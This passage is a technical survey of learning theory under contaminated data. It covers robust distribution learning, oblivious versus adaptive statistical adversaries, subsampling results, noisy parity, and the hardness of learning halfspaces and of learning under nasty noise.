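A finite cover guarantees robustness, but a class can be robust without one. An example is the class of distributions that each always produce one fixed whole number. Any two of them are at distance 1, so no finite set covers the class, and by the packing bound no purely private learner exists.

The robust learner outputs the point mass at the value that occurs most often in the sample. For an arbitrary source p, the point mass at a is at distance 1 − p(a), so the closest member of the class is the point mass at the most probable value. By the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, about 3,000 draws estimate the probabilities of all whole numbers at once to within 0.05, with probability 95%. The most frequent value in the sample is then at most 0.1 less probable than the best one, so the error is at most opt + 0.1. With more data, the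 0.1 can be replaced by any ε > 0, so the class is robustly learnable with α = 1.

If the source produces 7 with probability 0.51 and 8 with probability 0.49, the learner may well pick 8, but its error is only 0.02 higher than if it had picked 7. Removal alone does not change a point mass, since the remaining samples are all the same number. Every clean draw reveals the whole source, as in the regression class whose labels encode the function.

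### Bell curves and their mixtures

Like point masses, the class of bell curves with standard deviation 1 and any mean has no finite cover, because the curves with means 0, 10, 20 and so on are almost at distance 1 from one another. Bun and colleagues give it as the simplest natural class that is learnable but has no purely private learner.

The median of the data is a robust estimate of the mean. If the source is within η of the clean curve, the source's median splits the clean curve into two parts whose probabilities are within η of ½. For η = 0.01, this median is therefore at most 0.025 from the true mean, which puts the estimated curve within about 0.01 of the clean one in total variation. For η = 0.4, the bounds are 1.28 and 0.48. For all η below ½, the total variation error is below 2η, plus an ε for the finite sample.

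A more general argument covers unknown standard deviations and several dimensions. The proof for hypothesis selection requires accurate estimates of the probability of every Yatracos set, meaning a set on which one candidate is at least as probable as another. A finite list of candidates has finitely many such sets, but uniform convergence also holds for infinitely many sets if their VC dimension is finite. The selection method then works on the whole class, with α = 3 and no cover.

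One Gaussian density exceeds another wherever a quadratic polynomial is positive. In one dimension, such a set is an interval, a half-line or everything outside an interval, and the VC dimension is 3. In d dimensions, the VC dimension is at most (d + 1)(d + 2)/2, or 66 for d = 10. The number of draws needed is then on the order of d²/ε².

The properties so far compare as follows.

| Property | Does it guarantee robustness? | Q_g | Point masses | Bell curves, standard deviation 1 |
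|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression of clean samples | No | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| Approximately private learner | No | Has it | Has it | Has it |
| Purely private learner, or finite cover at every accuracy | Yes, α = 3 | Lacks it | Lacks it | Lacks it |
| Yatracos sets of finite VC dimension | Yes, α = 3 | Lacks it | Has it | Has it |

Bell curves in d dimensions also have robust compression schemes. Ben-David, Bie and colleagues used one in their public-data paper to build a learner with error at most 3 · opt + ε, where opt is the distance from the private source to the nearest bell curve. The learner needs on the order of d public draws, which may come from a different source up to ⅓ away from the private one. If the data come from an exact bell curve, d + 1 public draws are enough, but fewer than d are never enough, however much private data there is.

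Mixtures of k bell curves are robustly learnable too. *Near-optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Robust Learning of Gaussians Mixtures* shows that, up to logarithmic factors, kd²/ε² draws are both enough and necessary. If the curves' axes line up with the coordinates, kd/ε² is enough. The constant α is 9 for mixtures, and the method can lower it to any value above 6. This is worse than the 3 for finite lists, but it doesn't depend on k, d or η. These results cover the number of draws, not the computing time. Lechner and colleagues list a separate line of work, begun in 2016, on efficient robust algorithms for bell curves and their mixtures.

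### Whether an artificial class matters

Q_g is not a realistic model of data. Lechner and colleagues contrast it with a natural problem that Canonne and colleagues studied in 2023, testing the mean of a Gaussian, where letting the adversary see the sample raises the number of draws needed by a polynomial factor. For Q_g, the gap between two kinds of adversary can be infinite.

In classification, the reduction by Hopkins and colleagues turns any learner for clean data into an agnostic one without using anything about the class. Although Q_g is artificial, it rules out a similar reduction for distributions, because a reduction that worked for every class would work for Q_g. Every proof that a class of distributions stays learnable when samples are removed must therefore use some fact about that class. For bell curves, it is enough that their Yatracos sets have quadratic boundaries.

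Mixtures of bell curves with rational parameters and no limit on the number of curves could replace the uniform distributions in the construction, because any list of distributions can be given identifying points. The proofs still go through with different constants, and the identifying points are then the only unnatural part of the construction.

Q_g is not evidence that natural classes fail, because they may have no equivalent of its identifying point. In a mixture of bell curves, an adversary with η = 0.01 can delete a whole component of weight 0.01. The learner then misses that component, but the remaining data still determine the others, so the loss is about 0.01. In tier 100 of Q_g with g(t) = t², the loss was 99 times the share removed, because the deleted point was the only usable evidence about the uniform part.

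## 2022 to 2025: adversaries who see the sample can also defeat learners by adding data

The guarantee for added data assumes that the adversary fixes the foreign distribution before the learner draws its sample. Ben-David and colleagues left open whether the guarantee extends to an adaptive adversary, who sees all m clean draws and then inserts up to ηm points. Half of their proof extends, because the list of candidates built from the first part of the sample still contains a good one. The other half uses the second part of the sample to choose from the list, which requires candidates that are independent of that part. An adaptive adversary sees both parts before adding points, so it can create a false candidate tailored to the second part.

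In 2025, Lechner and colleagues proved that for some classes no learner can get around this problem, although two papers had given reasons to expect that a different learner could. Their example is Q_g, the 2023 class in which each member has a rare identifying point. For every α, an adaptive adversary who only adds data can defeat every learner for this class.

### Random subsamples

Blanc, Lange and colleagues asked in *On the power of adaptivity in statistical adversaries* (2021, revised 2022) whether every algorithm that works against an oblivious adversary has a counterpart that works against an adaptive one. The original algorithm may fail against an adaptive adversary. Suppose it reads 10,000 fair coin flips and answers yes if the number of heads is a multiple of 100. It answers yes about 1% of the time, and an oblivious adversary who mixes in 1% of flips from another source can hardly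 change that. An adaptive adversary can count the heads and add up to 99 more, so that the algorithm always answers yes.

Subsampling solves this problem. The learner asks for M draws, many more than the n the algorithm needs. After the adversary adds its points, the learner passes n randomly chosen points to the algorithm. The adversary doesn't know which points the algorithm will receive, so it can't control the number of heads among them.

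Blanc and colleagues proved that this works for added data and every algorithm, as long as the set X of possible outcomes is finite. If M is on the order of n⁴ · ln|X|/ε³, the adaptive adversary can change the probability of any result by at most ε more than an oblivious one could. (The paper prints ε² in the denominator, but its proof gives ε³.) For a learner, the relevant result is an output too far from the true source. The proof has four steps.

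1. The n points that reach the algorithm are independent draws from a mixture of two lists, the M clean draws and the points that the adversary added. The adaptive adversary therefore acts like an oblivious one, except that a list of M draws replaces the clean distribution.
2. Drawing n times from this list looks the same as drawing n times from the clean distribution unless the same entry comes up twice, which has probability at most n²/(2M).
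3. For the same reason, n draws from any foreign distribution look almost the same as n draws from a list of n²/ε foreign points. The adversary therefore has at most |X| to the power n²/ε different options worth considering.
4. For one fixed foreign list, changing a single clean draw changes the probability of a yes by at most n/M. By McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far such a quantity strays from its average, the clean draws are unrepresentative with probability at most 2e^(−2ε²M/n²). The adversary picks the foreign list after seeing the clean draws, so they have to be representative for all lists at once. Multiplying the failure probability by the number of lists gives the bound on M.

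Step 4 applies uniform convergence again, over foreign lists instead of functions. With n = 100, ε = 0.1 and a billion possible outcomes, M is about a trillion. Squaring the number of outcomes only doubles M.

The factor ln|X| is unavoidable for subsampling. To show this, Blanc and colleagues let each outcome be a string of d plus and minus signs, so that ln|X| is proportional to d. The clean distribution is uniform over these strings, and the algorithm answers yes if every string in its sample resembles another. Two random strings of 10,000 signs agree in about 50% of their positions, with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. Clean samples therefore fail the test, and strings that an adversary chose in advance don't resemble the clean draws either.

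An adaptive adversary can take the clean strings in groups of 25 and, for each group, add the string that follows the group's majority in every position. This string agrees with each member of its group in about 58% of positions. If M is larger, the groups must be larger, or a random subsample will rarely contain both a clean string and its group's majority string, but the majority of a larger group agrees with each member in fewer positions. The attack works until M is on the order of nd, up to logarithmic factors.

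Blanc and colleagues had other reasons for optimism. Statistical query algorithms, which use the data only through averages over the sample, need no change, and as far as they knew, every algorithm proven robust to adversarial noise could be written in this form. They also showed that, for a fixed ε, if any algorithm can match the oblivious guarantee with m draws, subsampling from on the order of m² draws can too. In 2021, Deng and colleagues had found a feature-selection method that often picks the wrong features when an adversary adds data after seeing the sample, but not when the adversary adds data beforehand, and subsampling repairs that method.

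### Deletion costs only a polynomial factor

Blanc and Valiant (2024), in *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, extended the result to deletions, replacements and changed labels. Their bound depends on d, the number of values the adversary can give to any one draw, instead of the number of outcomes. A sample on the order of n⁴(ln d)²/ε⁴ is enough. An adversary who deletes can only keep a draw or remove it, so d is 2. An adversary who adds can fill an empty slot with any outcome, so d is |X|.

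Their proof can't simply replace each adaptive adversary with a single oblivious one. Suppose an adversary can change half of a sample of fair coin flips. An adaptive adversary can flip whichever side is rarer, so the sample is all heads half of the time and all tails the other half. Any two draws in the sample then agree, whereas two independent draws from a single distribution that gives heads half of the time agree only half of the time. But choosing at random between two oblivious adversaries, one that makes every flip heads and one that makes every flip tails, has exactly the same effect as the adaptive adversary.

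Blanc and Valiant proved that, for every adaptive adversary, some random choice among oblivious adversaries imitates it after subsampling. In their proof, they reveal a small random part of the corrupted sample. Given that part, the draws in the subsample are nearly independent, and in most cases their distribution is close to one that an oblivious adversary could have produced.

The bound for deletion doesn't depend on the number of outcomes, so it also covers classes with infinitely many outcomes. A class that is robustly learnable when an oblivious adversary removes mass is therefore also robustly learnable when an adaptive adversary deletes draws. Q_g is not robustly learnable in either case.

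The learner may still need a much larger sample. Suppose the source is uniform over an unknown set of at most k elements, and the learner must estimate the set's size to within a constant factor after the adversary removes half of the data. Blanc and Valiant show that about √k draws suffice against an oblivious adversary, up to logarithmic factors, because enough repeated elements remain. An adaptive adversary can delete the repeats, so the learner needs on the order of k draws. For k = 1,000,000, that means thousands of draws against an oblivious adversary and about a million against an adaptive one.

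### Making two sources look the same

Lechner and colleagues' proof starts with deletion and then converts the attack into one that adds data. They say that a pair of adversaries confuses samples of size m, with parameters γ and ζ, if there are a member p and a random rule Q for choosing a member q such that

- every q that the rule can choose is more than γ away from p, and
- m draws from p, after one adversary has corrupted them, and m draws from a random q, after the other has corrupted them, differ in distribution by less than ζ.

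By the lemma on look-alike samples, for every learner there is then a source on which its error exceeds γ/2 with probability at least ½ − ζ/2. If γ is at least 2αη + 2ε and the adversaries can make the samples look alike at every sample size m, no learner can guarantee error αη + ε.

In Q_g, fix a tier j and a very large set B, and call the member with set B wide. Let A be a random subset of B with a elements, where a is large but much smaller than |B|, and call the member with set A narrow. The wide member and a narrow one are almost 1/j apart.

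The adversary deletes identifying points until none are left or it reaches its limit of ηm deletions. It uses any remaining deletions on other draws chosen at random, so the size of the remaining sample doesn't depend on the source. Like the censor in the oblivious case, this adversary doesn't need to know the source.

The remaining sample contains copies of (0, 0) and numbers from the set. The counts of each have the same distribution for the wide member as for a random narrow one. As in the earlier comparison of uniform distributions, if no number repeats, a sample from a random subset A has the same distribution as a sample from B. The two cases can therefore differ only if a number repeats or an identifying point survives.

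- If a is at least 16m², the expected number of repeated pairs is at most 1/32, so the probability of any repeat is too.
- On average, the sample contains m/g(j) identifying points. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds t times its average with probability at most 1/t. If η = 32/g(j), the number of identifying points therefore exceeds the budget with probability at most 1/32.

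Both failures can happen under either source, so ζ is at most 4/32, or 1/8, and the learner fails with probability at least 7/16. Markov's inequality gives a loose bound, but it holds for samples of any size. When ηm is below 1, the adversary can't delete anything, but the sample contains an identifying point with probability at most 1/32.

### Adding the point that the other source would have shown

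An adversary who can only add data can't remove the true identifying point, but it can add a false one. Let K be the number of times the true identifying point appears in the sample.

If the source is the wide member, the adversary picks a random subset A of B that has a elements and contains every number in the sample, then adds K copies of A's identifying point. If the source is a narrow member, the adversary adds K copies of B's identifying point.

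In both cases, the learner sees K copies of B's point, K copies of A's point, and numbers that all lie in A and therefore also in B. If no number repeats, the corrupted samples have the same distribution, so the learner can only guess which of the two identifying points is false.

Lechner and colleagues prove a general version for any class in which a deletion adversary makes two sources hard to tell apart. The adding adversary works out what the deletion adversary would leave of its sample. It then randomly generates a full sample that the other source could have produced and that deletion would have reduced to the same remainder. Finally, it adds to its own sample the points that deletion would have removed from the second one. The corrupted samples differ in distribution by no more than the remainders do, so ζ stays the same. For η below ½, the budget stays the same too.

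### Why the timing matters

This example shows what the adversary gains by seeing the sample first. Let g(t) = t² and take tier 10. The true set contains a million numbers between 1 and 100 million. A sample of 1,000 draws contains about 900 copies of (0, 0), 90 numbers from the set and 10 copies of the identifying point. The adversary adds 10 copies of a false point that identifies another set of a million numbers.

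If the adversary must choose the false set before the draw, that set contains about 1% of the true set's numbers. About 89 of the 90 numbers in the sample lie outside it, so the learner can rule it out.

An adversary who chooses after the draw can pick a set that contains all 90 numbers and 999,910 others. Both members are then consistent with everything in the sample, but they are about 0.099 apart. Hypothesis selection can't distinguish them. The Yatracos set, where the false member gives each point at least as much probability as the true one does, contains every number in the sample. This set has probability about 0.90 under the true member but contains 99% of the corrupted data. The same is true with the two members swapped, so both score about 0.09.

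A new draw from the source would fall outside the false set 99% of the time, so the learner could identify the true member if it had draws that the adversary hadn't seen. Setting aside part of the sample doesn't help, because the adversary sees the whole sample before adding anything, and neither does drawing a larger sample, because the class contains sets of every size.

### One adversary that defeats every learner

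The argument so far uses different adversaries for the wide member and the narrow members. It doesn't rule out a learner that succeeds whenever it knows which adversary it is facing, since such a learner could ignore the points it knows to be false. Lechner and colleagues therefore also constructed a universal adversary, a single strategy that defeats every learner, including those designed with that strategy in mind.

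A bundle is the set of points that the deletion adversary would remove from a sample. In Q_g, it consists of the copies of the identifying point, plus enough ordinary draws to reach the size of the budget. Each sample contains one bundle, which is wide if the sample comes from the wide member and narrow if it comes from a narrow member. The universal adversary picks a whole number u between 0 and k at random, then adds u wide bundles and k − u narrow ones.

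Suppose k = 2. If the wide member is the source, the corrupted sample contains 1, 2 or 3 wide bundles, each with probability ⅓. If a narrow member is the source, it contains 0, 1 or 2. A count of 1 or 2 is equally likely in both cases, so it gives the learner no information. Only a count of 0 or 3 reveals the source.

In general, the random count adds 1/(k + 1) to ζ, and the k bundles need a budget of kη. With ζ = 1/8 and k = 2, every learner fails with probability at least 27%. With k = 10, this lower bound rises to 39%, but the budget is five times as large. Even k = 1 is enough for the theorem, with a failure probability of at least 19% and a budget of η.

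The structure of Q_g also allows a simpler universal adversary, which needs neither a wide member nor a random count. Let the true set be a random set of size a from a very large range. The adversary picks another random set of size a that contains every number in the sample, and adds as many copies of that set's identifying point as the sample has of the true set's. Given the corrupted sample, the two sets are equally likely to be the true one. The two members are almost 1/j apart, so any output is at least about 1/(2j) from one of them. With η = 32/g(j), the adversary runs out of budget with probability at most 1/32, so the learner has error at least about 1/(2j) with probability at least 48%.

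### The inequalities with numbers

Lechner and colleagues choose a tier j with g(j) ≥ 1024αj, which exists for every α because g grows faster than linearly. For α = 1 and g(t) = t², the first such tier is j = 1,024, where g(j) = 1,048,576. They set η = 32/g(j) and use the universal adversary with k = 2, which has a budget of 2η.

| Quantity | In units of 1/1,048,576 | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the identifying point | 1 | 0.00000095 |
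| Total probability of the numbers from the set | 1,023 | 0.000976 |
| Deletion budget η | 32 | 0.0000305 |
| Budget of the universal adversary, 2η | 64 | 0.0000610 |
| Error allowed for α = 1 and ε = 2/g(j) | 66 | 0.0000629 |
| Lower bound on the distance between the sources | 511.5 | 0.000488 |
| Error that the adversary forces | 255.75 | 0.000244 |

The forced error is almost four times the allowed error. The paper's lower bound on the distance is half the probability of the numbers. If B is much larger than A, the true distance is almost 1/1,024, which doubles the forced error. This one tier then rules out every α up to 7. (At one point, Lechner and colleagues need the distance to exceed a sum that they give as 256α/g(j). The sum is in fact 132α/g(j), so the requirement is easier to meet than they state.)

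A sample of 10 million draws contains, on average, about 9.5 identifying points and 9,756 numbers. If the narrow sets have 10 billion elements, the probability that some number repeats is below 0.5%. The universal adversary adds about 610 points, of which only about 19 are identifying points and the rest are padding. For a larger sample, the adversary uses larger sets.

### Other functions of the contamination level

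Lechner and colleagues also consider guarantees of the form f(η) + ε instead of αη + ε, where f is any continuous increasing function with f(0) = 0. For every such f, there is a function g for which Q_g is learnable from clean data, but an adaptive adversary can prevent the guarantee either by adding data or by deleting it. With g(t) = t⁴, for example, the adversary can force an error of order η^(1/4), which rules out f(η) = √η.

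Lechner and colleagues leave open whether one learnable class could violate the guarantee for every f at once. No learnable class can. The earlier argument about batches showed that the error for every learnable class goes to zero with η, and it also works against an adaptive adversary if the learner picks its batches at random. A learner that doesn't know η can compare the results for different batch sizes. Every learnable class therefore satisfies the guarantee for some f that depends on the class, although f may go to zero very slowly. The same argument works for deletions.

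### Why this doesn't contradict the equivalence theorems

Blanc and colleagues proved that adding data after the sample is drawn harms a learner no more than adding it beforehand, provided the learner gets a larger sample. Lechner and colleagues proved that for Q_g, adding data afterward does more harm. The results don't conflict because the sample size Blanc and colleagues require grows with the logarithm of the number of possible outcomes, which is infinite for Q_g.

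Blanc and colleagues considered the logarithmic dependence on |X| mild, because ln|X| is proportional to the number of bits needed to write down a single draw. They also argued that assuming a finite X is reasonable, since any algorithm reads only finitely many bits of each draw. The clean-data learner for Q_g also reads finitely many bits, but no single limit on this number holds for all members, because an identifying point must specify one of infinitely many sets.

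A bounded version of Q_g shows how the required sample size grows. If the sets may contain only numbers from 1 to N, there are 2^N − 1 sets and as many identifying points in each tier, so ln|X| is at least about 0.69N. If N is a billion, subsampling works in principle, but it multiplies the sample size by hundreds of millions or more. Whatever method the learner uses, the simple universal adversary succeeds as long as it can find a suitable set that contains every number in the sample, which is possible until the learner has on the order of N draws. Distribution learning can therefore require a sample size that grows with the logarithm of the number of outcomes, even without subsampling.

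### A polynomial gap in a natural problem

Q_g is an artificial class, but adaptive adversaries also increase the amount of data needed for an ordinary statistical problem, Gaussian mean testing. The data come from a bell curve in many dimensions with known spread, and the task is to decide whether its mean is zero or at least a given distance from zero. According to Blanc and Valiant, Canonne and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for suitable dimensions and distances, n draws are enough against an oblivious adversary who adds data, but at least about n^(4/3) are necessary against an adaptive one, up to logarithmic factors. For n = 1,000, n^(4/3) is 10,000.

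The gap exceeds any constant factor as n grows, but the problem stays solvable against both adversaries. Subsampling guarantees this once the data are rounded to finitely many values. For Q_g, no finite sample is enough against the adaptive adversary.

Bell curves can also be learned robustly against adaptive adversaries. Q_g is vulnerable because the candidates, and therefore the Yatracos sets, depend on points the adversary adds. If a class has a finite cover at every accuracy, the learner can fix the candidates before seeing any data. If its Yatracos sets have finite VC dimension, as they do for bell curves, uniform convergence applies to every candidate the adversary could create. Adding or deleting a share η of the points changes the share of the sample in any set by at most η, so hypothesis selection still gets within 2η + ε of the true source. Classes that meet either condition can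 therefore be learned robustly against all four kinds of adversary.

Whether learnable classes in general remain learnable from contaminated data depends on the type of contamination and its timing. Ben-David and colleagues proved the results for oblivious adversaries in the table below, and Lechner and colleagues completed the row for adaptive adversaries. The last row gives the overhead of converting a learner that withstands the oblivious adversary into one that withstands the adaptive adversary.

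| Does learnability from clean data guarantee robust learnability? | Adversary adds data | Adversary removes data |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious adversary | Yes, with error 2η + ε | No, Q_g is a counterexample for every α |
| Adaptive adversary | No, Q_g is a counterexample for every α | No, Q_g is a counterexample for every α |
| Sample size after conversion | Polynomial in n, times the logarithm of the number of outcomes | Polynomial in n, for any number of outcomes |

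## 1988 to 2026: classes that efficient learners can learn only from clean data

The learners in the earlier sections had unlimited computing time. Finding the function with the fewest mistakes may require searching a whole class, which can contain far more functions than any computer could check. An efficient learner must run in polynomial time, meaning its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length and of 1/ε. Under this requirement, contamination prevents learning much more often, even for yes/no classes of finite VC dimension, where the amount of data is no obstacle.

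Random label flips, a noise model that Angluin and Laird introduced in 1988, can make a class hard to learn even without an adversary. One class is easy to learn from clean data, but no one has yet found an efficient algorithm for learning it when labels flip at random.

### A hidden parity

A parity function on n-bit strings is defined by a hidden set of positions. It labels a string 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s in those positions, and 0 otherwise. Let z_j be 1 if position j is in the hidden set, and 0 otherwise. Each clean example (x, y) then gives a linear equation, z₁x₁ + … + z_nx_n = y, in arithmetic where 1 + 1 = 0.

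Suppose n = 3 and the hidden positions are 1 and 3. The learner sees three examples.

| Input | Equation with the clean label | Equation after one label flips |
|---|---|---|
| 110 | z₁ + z₂ = 1 | z₁ + z₂ = 1 |
| 011 | z₂ + z₃ = 1 | z₂ + z₃ = 1 |
| 111 | z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 0 | z₁ + z₂ + z₃ = 1 |
| Solution (z₁, z₂, z₃) | 1, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0 |

Gaussian elimination solves such a system by adding equations to each other. With the clean labels, the sum of the first and third equations is z₃ = 1. The second equation then gives z₂ = 0, and the first gives z₁ = 1. With the flipped label, the same steps give z₃ = 0, z₂ = 1 and z₁ = 0, so all three bits are wrong. The resulting function disagrees with the true one on four of the eight possible strings, which is no better than a coin flip. Any two different parities disagree on exactly half of all strings, so a parity with only one wrong bit would have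 the same error.

With more examples, the learner can find the error by searching all eight candidate parities. Suppose it sees each of the seven strings that contain a 1, and one label is wrong. The true parity disagrees with one label, while every other parity disagrees with at least three, because it differs from the true parity on four of the seven strings.

For n = 1,000, a sample of 1,010 clean examples determines the parity with probability above 99.9%, and elimination takes about a billion bit operations, or roughly a second. If 10% of the labels flip at random, 4,000 examples still determine the parity almost certainly, because the true parity disagrees with about 10% of the labels and every other parity with about 50%. But finding it by comparing parities would mean searching about 10³⁰¹ candidates. Kalai, Mansour and Verbin (2008), in *On Agnostic Boosting and Parity Learning*,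 stress that the difficulty is computational, since a number of examples proportional to n is enough.

Most efficient learners can be adapted to random label noise because they use the data only through averages, and random flips change averages in a predictable way. Kalai and colleagues call Gaussian elimination the one striking exception. It needs every equation to be correct, and averages over parity data reveal almost nothing about the hidden set. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) uses parity as its standard case of a class whose individual examples contain information that averages miss.

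### The best known algorithms for noisy parity

One way to deal with noise is to repeatedly pick n examples at random, solve the system as if all their labels were right, and test the answer on other examples. At 10% noise, a batch of 100 examples is clean about once in 38,000 attempts, which is feasible, but a batch of 1,000 is clean only about once in 6 × 10⁴⁵.

The same trick works for any efficient learner if the noise is rare enough. If the learner needs m examples and the noise rate is about ln(m)/m, then on average one in every m batches of m examples is clean. Kearns and Li used this idea to make clean-data learners tolerate malicious noise at rates of order log(m)/m. Tolerating much higher rates requires a method specific to the class.

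Blum, Kalai and Wasserman found a better method for parity at constant noise rates. Its central idea is to add up as few equations as possible (Kothari, Lin and Manohar, 2026, *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*). If each equation is right with probability 1 − η, the sum of t equations is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − 2η)^t. At η = 0.1, this probability is 82% for two equations and 51.4% for 16. Ordinary elimination with n = 256 adds about 128 equations for each hidden bit, so the result is right with probability only about ½ + 2 × 10⁻¹³.

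The method finds short sums in four steps.

1. Divide the n positions into ½ log₂ n blocks. For n = 256 this gives four blocks of 64 bits.
2. Sort the examples into buckets by their last block. In each bucket, add one example to all the others, which turns their last block into zeros.
3. Repeat with the next block until only one block is left. Each round at most doubles the number of original equations in a sum, so no sum contains more than √n of them, or 16 here.
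4. Among the remaining sums, find one with a single 1 in its input. Its label is a noisy vote on one hidden bit. Take the majority over many votes from separate batches of examples.

In this case, about 12,000 votes are enough to get one bit right with probability 99%. The buckets require far more examples, because a block of 64 bits has 2⁶⁴ possible values, and each batch needs roughly that many examples for most of them to share a bucket with another. In general, the method takes 2^O(n/log n) examples and about as much time. In 2005 Lyubashevsky reduced the number of examples to n^(1+γ), for any small constant γ, by building artificial examples out of real ones, but this increased the running time to 2^O(n/log log n).

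Both results were still the best known in September 2026, according to Kothari and colleagues. Their paper matches these running times on a different task, certifying that no parity fits much more than half of the labels when the labels are pure coin flips. For low noise rates, well below 1/log n, *Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) gives the best running time as e^Θ(ηn), which is also the time it takes to guess clean batches. According to the paper, theorists expect the problem to stay hard even at noise rates of order log²(n)/n, only slightly above the rate at which guessing takes polynomial time.

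Nobody has proved that noisy parity is hard, though cryptographers build encryption on the assumption that it is. *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN* (Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) lists as a central open question whether this assumption follows from the worst-case hardness of some problem, as it does for a related problem called Learning With Errors. Lower bounds for restricted kinds of algorithm are weak evidence that noisy parity is hard, because other algorithms can be faster. Kothari and colleagues proved that the sum-of-squares hierarchy, a powerful family of optimization methods, needs 2^Ω(n) time on certain noisy systems that their own algorithm handles in 2^O(n/log n).

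Learning parities is not much harder when an adversary picks which labels to flip than when the flips are random. For uniform inputs, *New Results for Learning Noisy Parities and Halfspaces* (Feldman, Gopalan and colleagues, 2006) showed how to turn adversarial label noise into random noise at a slightly higher rate. Kalai and colleagues gave a learner that handles adversarial label noise under any input distribution in time 2^O(n/log n), though its output need not be a parity.

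### Halfspaces: random noise is harmless, adversarial noise is not

Linear programming finds a linear classifier, also called a halfspace, from clean data in polynomial time. A variant of the perceptron algorithm from the 1990s can handle random label noise, but efficient learning fails when the label noise is adversarial.

Feldman and colleagues proved in 2006 that, unless P = NP, no efficient algorithm can find a halfspace that is right on 51% of the examples, even if some halfspace is right on 99%. Guruswami and Raghavendra proved the same result independently. One of the rules "always yes" and "always no" is right on at least half of the examples, so 51% is only slightly better than a trivial rule guarantees. The theorem also holds with any constant below 100% in place of 99% and any constant above 50% in place of 51%, but it only covers learners that must output a halfspace.

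Later work removed that restriction. Daniely did so in 2016 under an assumption about random logic formulas. *Hardness of Agnostically Learning Halfspaces from Worst-Case Lattice Problems* (Tiegel, 2022) did so by assuming that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard in the worst case. In M dimensions, polynomial-time learners can handle clean data, and also data on which the best halfspace has an error rate of order log(M)/M. Under these assumptions, when that rate is only a little higher, and still goes to zero as M grows, no polynomial-time learner gets its error noticeably below ½, whatever kind of rule it outputs. The allowed error α · opt + ε is far smaller than ½, so no constant α makes halfspaces robustly learnable in polynomial time.

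Tiegel's hard data form a cloud of thin parallel layers, whose labels alternate between yes and no along one secret direction. A learner that knew the direction could label almost every point correctly with a polynomial that changes sign between layers. A polynomial in a few variables is a halfspace in the larger space that has one coordinate for each product of variables, so some halfspace is almost always right. If the lattice assumption holds, an efficient learner that doesn't know the direction can't tell these data from a bell-curve cloud with random labels.

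Learning is easier when the distribution of the inputs is known. If they follow a standard Gaussian distribution in d dimensions, an algorithm by Kalai, Klivans, Mansour and Servedio reaches error opt + ε in time d^O(1/ε²), which is polynomial in d for any fixed ε. Tiegel showed that this exponent is close to optimal under the same lattice assumption. *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (2026) gives a hardness result for the narrower class of halfspaces whose boundary passes through the origin, assuming that Learning With Errors takes close to exponential time.

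### When nasty noise is no harder than malicious noise

So far the adversary has only changed labels. Malicious and nasty adversaries replace whole examples, and only a nasty one chooses which. How much this choice matters to an efficient learner depends on whether the input distribution is fixed, as Blanc and colleagues showed in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*

Malicious and nasty noise are nearly equivalent for learners that must work for every input distribution. If an efficient learner reaches error ε under malicious noise at rate η, then some efficient learner reaches error 1.01 · (ε(1 − η) + η) under nasty noise at the same rate. The proof splits the nasty adversary's changes into removing examples and adding examples. Removing examples changes the input distribution, but the learner works for every distribution. The added examples are ordinary malicious noise.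 The learner therefore has error ε on the remaining share 1 − η of the inputs and may be wrong on all of the removed share η. A nasty adversary also sees the sample before acting, and the proof deals with this by using the subsampling theorem of Blanc and Valiant.

This step explains why removal is less harmful in classification than in distribution learning. Removing inputs changes the input distribution but leaves a yes/no class the same, whereas removing the identifying point from a member of Q_g produces a distribution that is no longer in Q_g.

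### A key that a nasty adversary can hide

The equivalence between malicious and nasty noise fails when the input distribution is fixed. Blanc and colleagues proved that, for any ratio r, some class can be learned efficiently from uniform inputs under malicious noise at some rate η, but no efficient learner reaches even 51% accuracy on it under nasty noise at rate η/r. The proof assumes, as most of cryptography does, that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert.

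The class divides the inputs into two parts.

- On the value side, the labels come from a pseudorandom function, which looks like a table of coin flips to anyone without its secret key.
- On the key side, the labels spell out a codeword, which is a long string of bits that determines the key. The key side consists of many blocks of inputs, and every input in block j has the j-th bit of the codeword as its label.

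From clean data, the learner reads the codeword off the key side, computes the key and can then label everything. To make the key look uniformly random, the construction mixes the codeword with a short extra string, and the learner tries every possible value of that string. The class uses only codewords made up almost entirely of 0s, so the few blocks labelled 1 contain all the decisive information.

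A nasty adversary finds the examples from those blocks and changes their labels to 0. Every label on the key side is then 0, whichever function in the class is the target, and the learner has only the pseudorandom labels on the value side. A malicious adversary can't do this because it doesn't choose which examples it replaces. If a block contributes 1,000 clean examples labelled 1, the adversary can add 1,000 false examples labelled 0, but the clean ones stay in the sample. The learner sees conflicting labels in the block and treats its bit as unknown.

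Unknown bits do much less damage than wrong ones. A learner can use the code and the remaining bits to narrow the codeword down to a short list of candidates. It then computes a key for each candidate and picks the resulting function that makes the fewest mistakes on the sample.

Suppose the key side makes up 2% of the inputs and at most one bit in 1,024 of each codeword is a 1. The nasty adversary then has to change only one example in about 51,000. A code with enough such codewords can tolerate almost 1.1% unknown bits, so a malicious adversary has to control about one example in 4,500 to defeat the learner. The ratio is about 11. Under nasty noise, an efficient learner can label the key side almost perfectly but can only guess on the other 98%, for a total accuracy of 51%. (With the parameters printed in the proof, the key side is about half of the inputs, which would allow an accuracy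 of 75%. A smaller key side gives the stated 51%.)

The ratio grows slowly as p, the share of 1s in the codewords, shrinks. It is about log₂(1/p) + 1.4, so a ratio of 100 requires p to be around 2⁻⁹⁹ and codewords of more than 10²⁹ bits. The ratio can be arbitrarily large in theory, but it is closer to ten or twenty at any scale a computer could handle.

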